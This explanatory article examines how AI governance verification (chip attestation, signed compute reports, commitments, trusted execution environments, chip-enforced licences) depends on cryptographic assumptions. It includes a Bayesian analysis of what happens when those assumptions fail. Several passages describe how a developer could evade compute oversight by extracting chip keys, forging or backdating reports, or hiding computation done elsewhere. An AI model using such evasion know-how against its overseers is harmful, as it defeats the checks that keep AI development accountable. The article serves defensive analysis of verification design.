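# Cryptography as a dependency of AI oversight: what happens when security assumptions fail

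## What cryptography does in AI oversight

Cryptography is the study of methods for protecting information from people who want to read it, forge it or change it unnoticed. Researchers who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted these methods to let outsiders check how a company or state builds and uses AI. An oversight mechanism is any technical or institutional means by which an outsider checks or limits that activity, such as a reporting law, a site inspection or a chip that signs records of its own work. Many of the technical mechanisms, in use or proposed, stop working if their cryptography fails.

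### The prover and the verifier

In the literature on verification, the prover makes a claim about its AI activity and the verifier checks it. A developer reporting to a regulator is a prover, while each state under a treaty is both prover and verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that a prover wants to demonstrate compliance but also looks for ways around the checks and cheats wherever it expects not to get caught.

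The verifier needs evidence detailed enough to expose a false claim, but the prover wants to hide its models' weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), its training data, its methods and, if it is a state, its military uses of AI. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, and it has hindered arms control before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because inspectors would have needed access to trade secrets in civilian biotechnology. Verifiers can have secrets too. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer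 who sees the test in advance can train the model to pass it.

Cryptography is attractive for AI oversight because it can limit the information one party reveals to another. A human inspector notices and remembers more than the task requires. With checking software, both parties can read the code line by line beforehand and satisfy themselves that it will output only the agreed answer.

Many important claims in AI oversight are negative, such as that no undeclared training run took place or that no model exceeded the limit. These are much harder to prove than claims that something exists. Harack and colleagues see a partial solution in the fact that computing power is finite, so the more of it a prover accounts for, the less remains for hidden work.

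### An example: a limit on training compute

Compute is the amount of processing that goes into an AI system. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

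Suppose a system for verifying training compute existed. A developer declares that a training run stayed under an agreed threshold of 10^25 operations. Every chip in the developer's data centre counts its operations and regularly signs a report of the count, the time and the chip's identity. The reports enter a log that makes later changes detectable, and a regulator checks the log against the declaration. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the threshold corresponds to about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days.

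Even if every report is genuine, the developer could withhold some. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes compute accounting to address this. Each signed record includes the amount of computation used, and the verifier compares the total with what the known stock of chips could have done. A data centre with 20,000 chips can provide 14.4 million chip-hours in thirty days. If the reports for the declared run cover 5 million, the remaining 9.4 million are enough to hide a second run above the threshold. The developer therefore has to produce reports for its other work as well. These need not account for every hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) asks for reports covering enough of the chip-hours that the remainder could not support a large training run. Cryptography cannot establish how many chips there are, so the regulator must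 still find that out another way, such as by counting them.

### The basic tools

**Hash functions.** A hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length, often 256 bits. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), list two properties a good hash function must have: nobody should be able to find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or two different inputs that produce the same one. Altering one digit in a usage report gives a completely different fingerprint, so a regulator who keeps the fingerprint of a log or model file can tell years later whether the developer is showing the same one.

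A digital signature uses two mathematically related keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a report, a chip computes a signature from the private key and the report's fingerprint (its hash). Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. A valid signature is not evidence that the text is true. For example, a chip with a faulty counter will produce a valid signature on a wrong count.

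**Certificates.** The regulator also has to know that a public key belongs to a real chip and not to a program the developer wrote to imitate one. A certificate is a statement, signed by some authority, that ties a public key to a named owner. The manufacturer is the natural authority for chips because it can certify each key at the factory. The regulator then needs only the manufacturer's public key to check reports from millions of chips. But Barker and Barker warn that anyone who obtains an authority's private key can create fraudulent certificates, which in the compute example would allow reports from chips that do not exist.

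**Encryption** makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient can decrypt it. Systems usually combine the two, using the slower public-key method to agree on a new symmetric key. In oversight, encryption mainly benefits the prover. A competitor could learn the size and timing of a developer's training runs from its usage reports, so the developer will want only the regulator to be able to read them.

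**Commitments.** A commitment is a digital value that binds the prover to a piece of data without revealing it. In the simplest kind, the prover publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is a hash function, *r* is a long random number and *m* is the data. The prover can later open the commitment by revealing *r* and *m*. The random number keeps easily guessed data hidden. Without it, a regulator holding a commitment to a compute total could hash every plausible total until one matched.

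Harack and colleagues make commitments central to their schemes because commitments let a verifier check records by sampling. The prover commits to all its records, the verifier picks a few at random, and the prover opens only those. The prover cannot replace false records after learning which ones the verifier chose, because it has already committed to them. If a share *f* of the records is false and the verifier opens *k* of them, the chance of missing every false one is roughly (1 − *f*)^*k*. With one record in a hundred false and 300 opened, that chance is about 5 percent, however many records there are in total.

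Two more complex tools build on these. Attestation is a signed report by a device about its identity and the software it runs. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### What "secure" means

Cryptographers usually claim that the best known attack on a system takes more work than anyone can do, not that an attack is impossible. They measure this work in bits. Under the definition in NIST's glossary entry for *security strength*, a system has a strength of S bits if breaking it takes roughly 2^S basic operations, so each added bit doubles the work. The usual minimum for new systems is 112 or 128 bits. At 128 bits, an attack takes about 3.4 × 10^38 operations. Even if trying a key took only one floating-point operation, rather than the many it actually takes, that would equal the computation of 34 trillion training runs at the EU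 threshold.

The comparison is less reassuring for weaker algorithms. NIST no longer considers 80 bits of security sufficient, and 2^80 operations is only about an eighth of the number performed in one training run at the threshold. The comparison is rough because a floating-point operation is not equivalent to testing a key. Still, the parties under oversight are among the few with computing power near that scale, so a weak algorithm that would stop an ordinary criminal may not stop them.

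The key length needed for a given strength depends on the system. According to Barker and Barker, 128-bit strength takes a 128-bit key in the symmetric cipher AES, a key of at least 256 bits in elliptic-curve signatures, and a 3,072-bit key in the older RSA system. Elliptic-curve signatures and RSA are public-key systems, and they need longer keys because attackers can use mathematical shortcuts instead of guessing the key. A hash function's strength in bits is only half the length of its fingerprints when an attacker is looking for any two inputs that share one, because the attacker can compute many fingerprints and compare them all with one another. With 256-bit fingerprints, computing about 2^128 of them gives about 2^255 pairs, enough for a fair chance of a match. These figures assume ordinary computers; a large quantum computer would drastically weaken elliptic-curve systems and RSA.

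Strictly speaking, nobody knows whether a better attack exists. A security proof in cryptography is normally conditional. It shows, for example, that anyone able to forge a signature could use the same method to solve a well-studied problem, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Forgery is therefore hard if the problem is hard, but the problem's hardness is an assumption, supported by decades of failed attempts by able people to solve it quickly. Proving that the problem is hard would also settle whether P equals NP, perhaps the best-known open question in computer science. Common hash functions lack even a conditional proof of this type, and trust in them rests directly on the record of failed attacks.

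A few cryptographic constructions do not assume that any problem is hard to solve, but they do not free oversight from such assumptions. For example, if a commitment hides its content even from a verifier with unlimited computing power, it must be consistent with more than one content, so a prover with unlimited computing power could open it in more than one way. Either the prover's secret or the verifier's guarantee must therefore depend on a problem being hard, and the scheme's designers choose which.

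### Assumptions about mathematics, machines and keys

A security assumption is something that must be true for a cryptographic tool to work, such as a mathematical problem being hard to solve. In the compute example, the regulator assumes that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key or find two usage reports with the same fingerprint.

Other assumptions concern code and hardware. The chip has to count correctly and sign only what it counted, and the regulator's software has to reject bad signatures. Barker and Barker note that a careless implementation of a sound algorithm can leak information about its key. *Cryptography and Computer Security* (Stanford Emerging Technology Review, 2026) adds that an attacker who finds a message too hard to decrypt will usually go after the computer that holds it before encryption or after decryption. Similarly, a dishonest developer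 could falsify the count before the chip signs it rather than try to forge the signature.

The remaining assumptions are about who holds the keys. Barker and Barker compare a key to the combination of a safe, since the strongest safe is useless against someone who knows the combination. The owner of a safe usually wants it to stay shut, but in AI oversight a chip's private key sits inside a building that the developer controls, and the developer may have a reason to extract it. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a system for signing training records, fingerprints the data and the resulting model during training and signs the record. Its prototype signs everything with a single key pair that the platform manages, so whoever controls that key can produce a valid record of a training job that never happened.

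Under NIST's definition of *estimated maximum security strength*, a figure such as 128 bits is the most a mechanism can attain, given assumptions about its algorithms, its parameters and how its users generate and protect their keys. These assumptions matter to Harack and colleagues' optimistic argument that cryptographic claims can be at least as reliable as physical ones. They point to the encryption of internet traffic, which has held up although anyone who broke it would gain enormously. That record is good evidence about the mathematics, but much weaker evidence about machines and keys held by the party under inspection, where most internet encryption never has to work.

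### What is in use in 2026

Signed software is routine. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, checks the signature on its firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the device) before running it. Some camera makers and AI companies also attach provenance labels to their output. These are signed statements about where an image or other file came from and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body, maintains the main standard for them.

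Chip attestation is sold commercially but has seen little use in public oversight. Its customers are mostly companies that rent cloud computers and want assurance that the operator cannot read their data. The H100 chip carries a key fused in at manufacture and can issue attestation reports. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Ansari judges that attestation able to withstand such an opponent still needs research and development. The two judgments are compatible because a regulator checking a company faces a different attacker from a state checking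 a rival.

The rest is still being researched. *AIBoMGen* is a proof of concept. Methods for proving after the fact how a developer trained a model are, according to Ansari, at an early stage, and zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for training runs of this size. The chips in the compute example could sign their reports today, but their counts would not yet be trustworthy. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and software with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop proper metering, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough to matter. Even proper metering could miss some computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for a tamper-resistant processor that would monitor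 an AI chip, lists as an open problem that a developer could do part of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data. The log's total would then be too low even though all its signatures were valid and its counts correct, because it would leave out the computation done elsewhere.

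## How oversight inherits security assumptions

A regulator cannot enforce a limit on training compute by watching computers run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The regulator therefore relies on signed reports, and it can trust them only as far as it trusts everything used to create, send and check them.

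### From the chip to the regulator

The developer in the example says that its run stayed under 10^25 operations. Five things must hold before the regulator can treat the chips' reports as evidence for this:

1. Each chip counts its operations correctly and runs only firmware that reports the true count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines signed workload records that depend for this on secure boot, the kind of firmware signature check that the H100 already performs.
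2. Each private key stays inside its chip.
3. The signature scheme and the hash function remain unbroken. This is the only purely mathematical assumption of the five.
4. The manufacturer certifies only real chips, and nobody else has the key with which it signs certificates.
5. The log keeps every report it receives, and the regulator's software checks the signatures, certificates and log entries correctly.

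The regulator also needs its separate count of the chips.

Harack and colleagues argue that the credibility of a digital claim typically depends on trust in every layer beneath it, including the networking hardware, processors, memory, operating system and applications. They advise assuming that any system has vulnerabilities unless it has survived extreme scrutiny for years or decades. They also warn that unrestricted physical access by a great power undermines any control built into hardware. They make an exception for some kinds of cryptographic proof, which a verifier can check on its own computer without knowing anything about the machine that generated them. With such a proof, the verifier would have fewer layers to trust, but it would still depend on the mathematics and its own computer.

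The reports support the developer's claim only if all five assumptions hold. If each is 98% likely to hold and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.98^5, or about 90%. The 98% and the probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real system. Making the mathematics certain would raise the total only to 0.98^4, or about 92%. If the assumptions are not independent, the total is still at least 90%, and it could be as high as 98% if they tend to hold or fail together.

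The harder problem is that a dishonest developer will look for the weakest part of the system. Harack and colleagues expect that if designers strengthen the hardware, cheaters will turn to cyber attacks instead. The regulator therefore has to estimate how likely each assumption is to hold when an opponent concentrates on breaking it, and a component's ordinary failure rate is of little use for that estimate.

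### What a break can do

A break anywhere in the chain can do four kinds of damage. The severity of each depends on whether anyone notices the break and whether it undermines evidence gathered earlier.

The most obvious risk is that the regulator may accept a false claim. A developer that has extracted its chips' keys can sign counts lower than the true ones, and the regulator's software will accept them because the signatures are valid. This usually goes unnoticed, since the forged reports pass every test that genuine ones pass. The effect on old records depends on which security assumption failed. Someone who obtains a signing key today can backdate a new report to last year. A method of finding two reports with the same fingerprint does less harm to old records, because the cheat has to prepare both reports before logging one of them, so fingerprints that the regulator received before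 anyone had the method are still reliable.

A break can also lead the regulator to reject a true claim. A rival who steals chip keys could sign reports of computation that never took place and push an honest developer's total over the limit. The manufacturer's key might also leak, forcing the regulator to stop accepting its certificates and reject reports from genuine chips along with the forgeries. The honest developer will protest, so this failure is visible, but a guilty developer would protest in the same way. If the regulator's decision also covers old reports, years of honest records will no longer count as evidence. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) explains why this kind of error matters as much as a missed violation. An inspector who always makes an accusation never misses a violation, but the false alarms would destroy the treaty.

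The third kind of damage is to the prover, whose secrets leak. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) notes that usage reports can expose a company's training schedule, and that records of outages may also show how reliable a country's computing base is. If the encryption on such reports fails, every stored message is exposed, and an eavesdropper who can read them has every reason to stay quiet. A new algorithm protects only later messages. Before agreeing to monitoring, a cautious developer or state will therefore consider what an opponent might learn from the stored data decades later.

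Finally, honest evidence can become less convincing because someone could have forged it. Suppose the keys of one chip model become public in March. A developer's report from January still carries a valid signature, but anyone could have made an identical one in April and backdated it. The report remains credible only if something else proves its date, such as a fingerprint that the regulator received in January. A guilty developer can also disown a signed report that shows a violation by claiming that someone forged it. This damage begins when people learn of the break, so it is always visible. It can also begin when people wrongly believe a break has happened.

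| Tool | Property that fails | Main consequence | Does anyone notice? | Does it reach old evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash function | Nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint | False claim accepted: the developer logs one report and later shows another | Usually not | Only back to the time when someone first had the method |
| Hash function | Nobody can find an input that matches a given fingerprint | False claim accepted: the developer replaces an old log | Only if someone kept a copy | Yes |
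| Digital signature | Only the key holder can sign | False claims accepted; genuine reports lose force | Not until the method or key becomes public | Yes, unless something else fixes the date |
| Certificate | Only the authority can certify a key | Reports from imaginary chips accepted; later, real chips rejected | Forgery no, rejection yes | Yes, for every certificate signed with that key |
| Encryption | Only the recipient can read the message | Secrets exposed | Rarely | Yes, for every stored message |
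| Commitment | The content stays hidden until the prover opens it | Secrets exposed: the regulator reads records it never asked to open | Rarely | Yes |
| Attestation | The device reports the software it really runs | False claim accepted: altered firmware passes as approved | Usually not | Back to the first tampering, whose date may be unknown |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only true statements have valid proofs | False claim accepted | Usually not | Back to the first use of the flawed system |
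| Verifier's software | It accepts all valid evidence and nothing else | True claims rejected or false ones accepted | Rejections yes, acceptances no | The verifier can check stored evidence again with corrected software |

### What a pass is worth when the check may be broken

A regulator is rarely certain that a check is sound. Suppose it puts the chance of a violation at 5% before seeing any evidence. Compliant developers always pass the check. Violators pass 1% of the time if the check is sound and every time if it is broken.

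Among 100,000 developers there would be 5,000 violators. If the check is certain to be sound, 50 of them pass alongside the 95,000 compliant developers, so the chance that a developer who passes is a violator is 50 in 95,050, or 0.05%. If there is instead a 10% chance that the check is broken, the expected number of violators who pass rises to 545, with 500 due to a possible break and 45 due to violators that a sound check would miss. The chance that a developer who passes is a violator is then 545 in 95,545, or 0.57%, nearly eleven times as high.

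In general, let *v* be the prior chance of a violation, *b* the chance that the check is broken, and *m* the share of violators that a sound check misses. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

P(violation | pass) = *v*[*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*] / (*v*[*b* + (1 − *b*)*m*] + 1 − *v*).

Improving the check reduces *m*, but the term in square brackets cannot fall below *b*. With these numbers, a risk of 0.52% would remain even if the check caught every violator when sound.

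The same limit applies to sampling. Opening 300 sealed records, as in the earlier example, leaves about a 5% chance of missing every false one. If there is also a 10% chance that the developer can swap records after learning which ones the regulator chose, a developer that passes still has a 0.75% chance of being in violation. Opening 1,000 records lowers this to 0.52%, and opening more barely helps. With 1,000 records opened, cutting the chance that the developer can swap them from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 0.05%. Past a certain point, the regulator gains more from testing its cryptography than from inspecting more records.

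Repeating a check does not help if one break would defeat every repetition. A regulator that treated two passes as independent would put the remaining risk at 0.06%, when it is still 0.52%. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that repetition can even reduce confidence. It models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If the line-up is biased, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. With a 1% chance of bias and an even prior chance of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If the chance of bias is one in 10,000, confidence peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. Witnesses at a fair line-up often disagree, so a long run of agreement suggests that the line-up is biased.

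In the compute example, confidence levels off without falling because compliant developers always pass, even when the check is sound. Real monitoring equipment, however, produces occasional false alarms, so the regulator would have some reason to suspect the reports if thousands of chips reported for years without a single anomaly. Gunn and colleagues found a similar error in cryptography, where software tests whether a number is prime when it generates some kinds of key. Some analyses of these tests leave out rare hardware faults and so understate the error rate by a factor of up to 2^80.

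This kind of mistake is common to very small probabilities of any sort. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster has really calculated the chance given that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A security level such as 128 bits also depends on the argument behind it being sound, so the tiny chance of guessing a key is almost no help in estimating the real risk.

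Uncertainty about an argument could mean that the risk is either higher or lower than stated. Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

The hard part is choosing *b*. As a rough guide to how often careful experts err, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. The figure may be lower for a hash function that experts have attacked for decades, and is probably much higher for new metering firmware on a chip in the developer's own building. A regulator without a precise value can still use the formula to check whether its conclusion would hold if *b* were 1%, 10% or 30%. Analysts of nuclear verification already use related methods. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn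 and colleagues, 2024) developed a Bayesian framework for the confidence that inspectors can place in their counts of treaty items. *An in-depth case study* (Beaumont, Day and colleagues) modelled an information barrier, a device that measures a warhead and shows the inspector only whether it passed. A regulator reading signed reports is in much the same position as that inspector, since neither can examine the data behind the result.

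### How a rumour can weaken an agreement

The example treats the 5% prior as fixed, but the prover's behaviour depends partly on what it believes about the check. O'Neill calls it myopic to analyse verification while ignoring how the other side will respond. Harack and colleagues list three purposes of verification: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let compliant parties show that they comply. A rumour that the cryptography has been broken can weaken deterrence and make it harder for compliant parties to show that they comply, even if the rumour is false and nobody cheats.

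Deterrence depends on the probability *q* that a violator passes the check. Cheating has a positive expected payoff when *q* times the gain exceeds (1 − *q*) times the penalty. With the sound check in the example, a penalty of about 1% of the gain is enough to deter. With a 10% chance of a break, the penalty has to be about 12% of the gain. If a rumour persuades the developer that the chance of a break is 50%, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain. If the developer has found a working break, it expects to pass every time, so the threat of a penalty no longer deters it.

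The regulator can work this out too. Suppose the rumour raises the regulator's estimate of the probability of a break from 10% to 30%, and its prior probability of a violation from 5% to 10% because it expects more developers to be tempted. The risk of a violation after a pass is now 3.3%, almost six times as high as before, although developers' behaviour may not have changed. Alarms also look more incriminating. O'Neill shows that a better verification system can leave an inspector less sure of guilt when an alarm sounds, because few parties would dare to cheat under it. By the same reasoning, once people doubt a system, they start to see a violation in an alarm that they would have put down to faulty equipment.

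A company under domestic law must keep reporting regardless of what the regulator thinks of its evidence, but a state can withdraw from an agreement. In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) studied what sustains an agreement without an outside enforcer and found that the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. If the converse also holds, states that lost faith in the cryptography would want more frequent checks. Harack and colleagues describe such agreements as repeated games, in which each party cooperates because it could detect and punish a violation by the other. A state may be certain that the hash function is sound and still worry that its rival has doubts, because its own honest reports would then no longer reassure the rival. Each might then prepare to leave because it expects the other to leave.

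Technical doubts can obstruct an arms-control agreement, as they did in the test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Supporters and opponents of a complete ban also disagreed about cavity decoupling, in which a tester muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. Decoupling did muffle explosions, but how much it would help a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. The two sides also had to judge how much risk was acceptable,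 which science alone could not settle.

A rumoured cryptographic break could play the same role, and it would be even harder to disprove. Anyone who knew the method could prove the rumour true by publishing two different files with the same fingerprint, which others could check in seconds, but no experiment could show that no intelligence agency has such a method. A government that wanted to leave an agreement could claim to have secret evidence of a break and refuse to produce it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed during the Reagan administration that it had never been clear how far worries about verification reflected a real desire for lasting agreements and how far they were a convenient way to prevent them. O'Neill warned that opponents of arms control could use the demand for unambiguous evidence to block worthwhile treaties.

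Daley expects doubt to reinforce itself in AI agreements. A monitored state that fears spying restricts access, which increases uncertainty. Domestic opponents use the uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. He proposes that the parties test possible evasions together before their positions harden, using threat models agreed in advance and independent replication. They would publish their conclusions and ranges of uncertainty but keep dangerous methods secret. For cryptography, they could also agree beforehand what would count as proof of a break and what would happen to existing records if someone produced it. This would make a vague rumour a weaker excuse for leaving an agreement, though it would not stop a government that wanted to leave.

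### Agreements that survived imperfect verification

These demands on verification may seem too strict. Harack and colleagues write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security seriously. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty achieved rather high certainty, but it took years to negotiate and covered only certain missiles. According to O'Neill, the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations asked only that verification allow a timely response to any militarily significant cheating. By that standard, a regulator could tolerate a 0.57% risk, or even a 3.3% risk, if a violation would do limited harm or be discovered in time to respond.

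*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those states have already managed. It recommends developing secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and starting with an incomplete verification system that has the legal authority and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Such a system could survive a break in one of its tools if someone had the authority to replace that tool.

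States have also refused agreements that they could not verify, so the historical record does not settle the matter. They did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved its verification problem, which took decades. Harack and colleagues think that AI's potential strategic value may lead states to demand similar certainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes strong verification as crucial whether or not the parties trust each other at the start.

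Cryptographic failures also differ from most of the gaps that arms control has tolerated. A seismometer misses small explosions more often than large ones, so negotiators can estimate how much cheating might escape it. Someone with a stolen certification key could hide a training run of any size, and the regulator might have no sign that anything had changed. Under the 1963 treaty, a violation would have been obvious whether or not the parties trusted each other's declarations. A compute agreement that depends entirely on signed reports would have no comparable way to detect violations, which is the main argument for combining the reports with evidence that the same cryptographic failure could not falsify.

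## Attestation and rules built into AI chips

In the compute example, the regulator has to know that each count comes from a real chip running approved firmware. The main way to check this is attestation, a signed report in which the chip identifies itself and its software. Other proposals would have the chip enforce the limit itself and stop working unless it has permission to continue. Both approaches depend on a few signing keys, and whoever holds those keys has power over every chip that accepts them.

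### Attestation step by step

Attestation begins in the factory, where the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and certifies the matching public key. The chip's root of trust consists of this secret key and the first code the chip runs, which the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. Every later check depends on them, and nothing else on the chip can verify them. The regulator has to assume that nobody copied the key at the factory or can read it out of the chip afterwards, because anyone with the key could sign reports in the chip's name on an ordinary computer.

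The damage depends on how many keys a cheating developer can get. To hide the 10,000-chip run from the earlier example, the developer would have to falsify the reports of 10,000 chips. If extracting each key took a week of laboratory work, one laboratory would need about 190 years. But a leak of keys from the factory could expose all the chips at once.

When the chip starts, it measures its software, which here means hashing it. The first code hashes the next piece of code before running it, that piece hashes the one after, and the chip adds each hash to a running record. If *m*ᵢ₋₁ is the record so far, the new record is

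*m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁, H(codeᵢ)).

The final value depends on every piece of code and on their order. Altered code can add to the record, but it cannot restore the approved value without breaking the hash function. This assumes that the first code to run works correctly and that the chip runs the code it hashed. If either assumption fails, altered firmware can run while the record matches the approved version. Even when both hold, a measurement only identifies the code. Approved firmware with an undiscovered flaw has the right hash, and may keep it even after an attacker exploits the flaw.

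The verifier then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with its measurements. This stops the operator from replaying an old report from when the chip was still running the approved firmware. The verifier relies on its random numbers being unpredictable, as well as on the signature scheme and the chip's key. If the operator could predict the numbers, it could collect signed reports in advance and change the firmware later.

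The verifier follows a chain of certificates to check whether the key belongs to a real chip. Typically, the manufacturer's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the individual chips. The manufacturer can then lock the root key away and use only the intermediate key in daily production. Someone who steals the intermediate key can certify chips that don't exist until the manufacturer revokes that key. Theft of the root key is worse, because the thief can create new intermediate keys and the verifier has no higher key to check them against.

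A certificate stays mathematically valid even if its key is stolen or the firmware has a flaw, so the verifier must also check a list of revoked certificates and withdrawn firmware versions. The list helps only if someone has noticed the problem and the verifier has the current version. A verifier that cannot get the list must either reject honest reports or accept reports it has not fully checked. If it accepts them, an attacker can keep using a revoked key by blocking the verifier's access to the list. Even with an up-to-date list, the verifier faces a similar choice when a flaw affects a whole generation of chips, and it must make that choice for all of them at once.

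Last, the verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values and decides whether the chip passes. If the list still includes firmware with a known flaw, every chip running that firmware will pass.

In May 2026, Nvidia described how it attests its chips when it made a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence generally available to owners of its data-centre chips. Software on the owner's server collects measurements from the chip, which signs them using certificates based on Nvidia's root of trust. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand, so a pass applies only to the chip's state at the time of the check.

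Nvidia therefore certifies the keys, supplies the reference values and makes the decision. A customer who already trusts Nvidia loses little from this arrangement. A regulator would want to make the comparison itself, and a rival state would have no reason to trust any party in the process. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites untrusted suppliers as an example of the "severe security challenges" facing verification built into chips.

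### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. A remote party can use attestation to check which program is inside before sending it any secrets. In the compute example, a TEE could add up the chips' counts and report to the regulator only whether the total was under the threshold. The developer would keep the details of its training runs private, and the regulator would know which program had produced the answer.

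*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes software of this kind, running on the ordinary processors that manage AI chips, as the most straightforward option for outsiders to build. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such systems to create a credible record of how a developer trained a model. If the TEE fails, an intruder may be able to read the developer's data, and the developer may be able to falsify the answer.

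Academic researchers have repeatedly defeated the TEEs of leading processor makers through physical access to the machine, in some cases recovering keys used in attestation. Intel and AMD respond that they do not claim these products resist attacks requiring such access. That position is defensible in the cloud market, where customers worry mostly about hackers and other customers' software, and where an operator that attacked its customers could lose its business. In AI oversight, the party under inspection has physical access to the machines, so the companies' exclusion applies to attacks by the party that attestation is meant to check.

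### Limits that the chip enforces

Attestation lets the regulator check what a chip is running but does not stop the chip from running it. The simplest form of enforcement is secure boot, in which the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and will not start without a valid one. Many devices add rollback protection. The chip stores a minimum version number in protected memory and rejects firmware below it, so an operator cannot reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Secure boot assumes that the manufacturer's signing key is secret, that the approved firmware is sound and that nobody can make the chip skip the check. Petrie and Aarne caution that secure boot does not fully resist physical attack. When secure boot fails, the developer can install firmware that ignores the limit and reports a false count.

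A usage licence is a signed permission that a chip needs to keep working. Petrie and Aarne suggest that new firmware could make existing chips depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, who would renew it only after auditors had seen evidence of compliance. Ansari describes a version built into the silicon, with up to 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling some of its essential logic. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip computes. The licensing authority issues a signed licence to refill the allowance, and the block checks the signature. A random number generated on the chip can tie each licence to a single use.

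Suppose each licence covers 10^21 operations. One chip from the compute example would use up a licence in about 29 days, and a training run at the threshold would need 10,000 licences. The authority could ration licences, but it could not tell from them alone whether the operations belong to one large run or many small ones. The scheme also assumes that the blocks count correctly, that only the authority can sign licences and that nobody can bypass the blocks. Each chip has thousands of blocks, so disabling one achieves little, but Ansari points out that they are exposed across the chip, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

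The most elaborate proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, the tamper-resistant monitor mentioned earlier. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes placing a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and everything it connects to, and sealing both in an enclosure. The processor could read the instructions and data that pass in and out, sign claims about them, and block work that breaks a rule. If someone interfered with the enclosure, a detector would wipe the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip. The detector would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

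In this design, the owner could set the rules alone, or a group of states could set them jointly. The guarantee processor might also require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. These controls work only if the enclosure detects an intrusion in time, the processor's code is correct and the rule-makers' keys stay secret. Ansari considers the guarantee processor easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks but calls it a single point of failure. Whoever controls it can both falsify the reports and lift the limits.

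### What a stolen signing key can do

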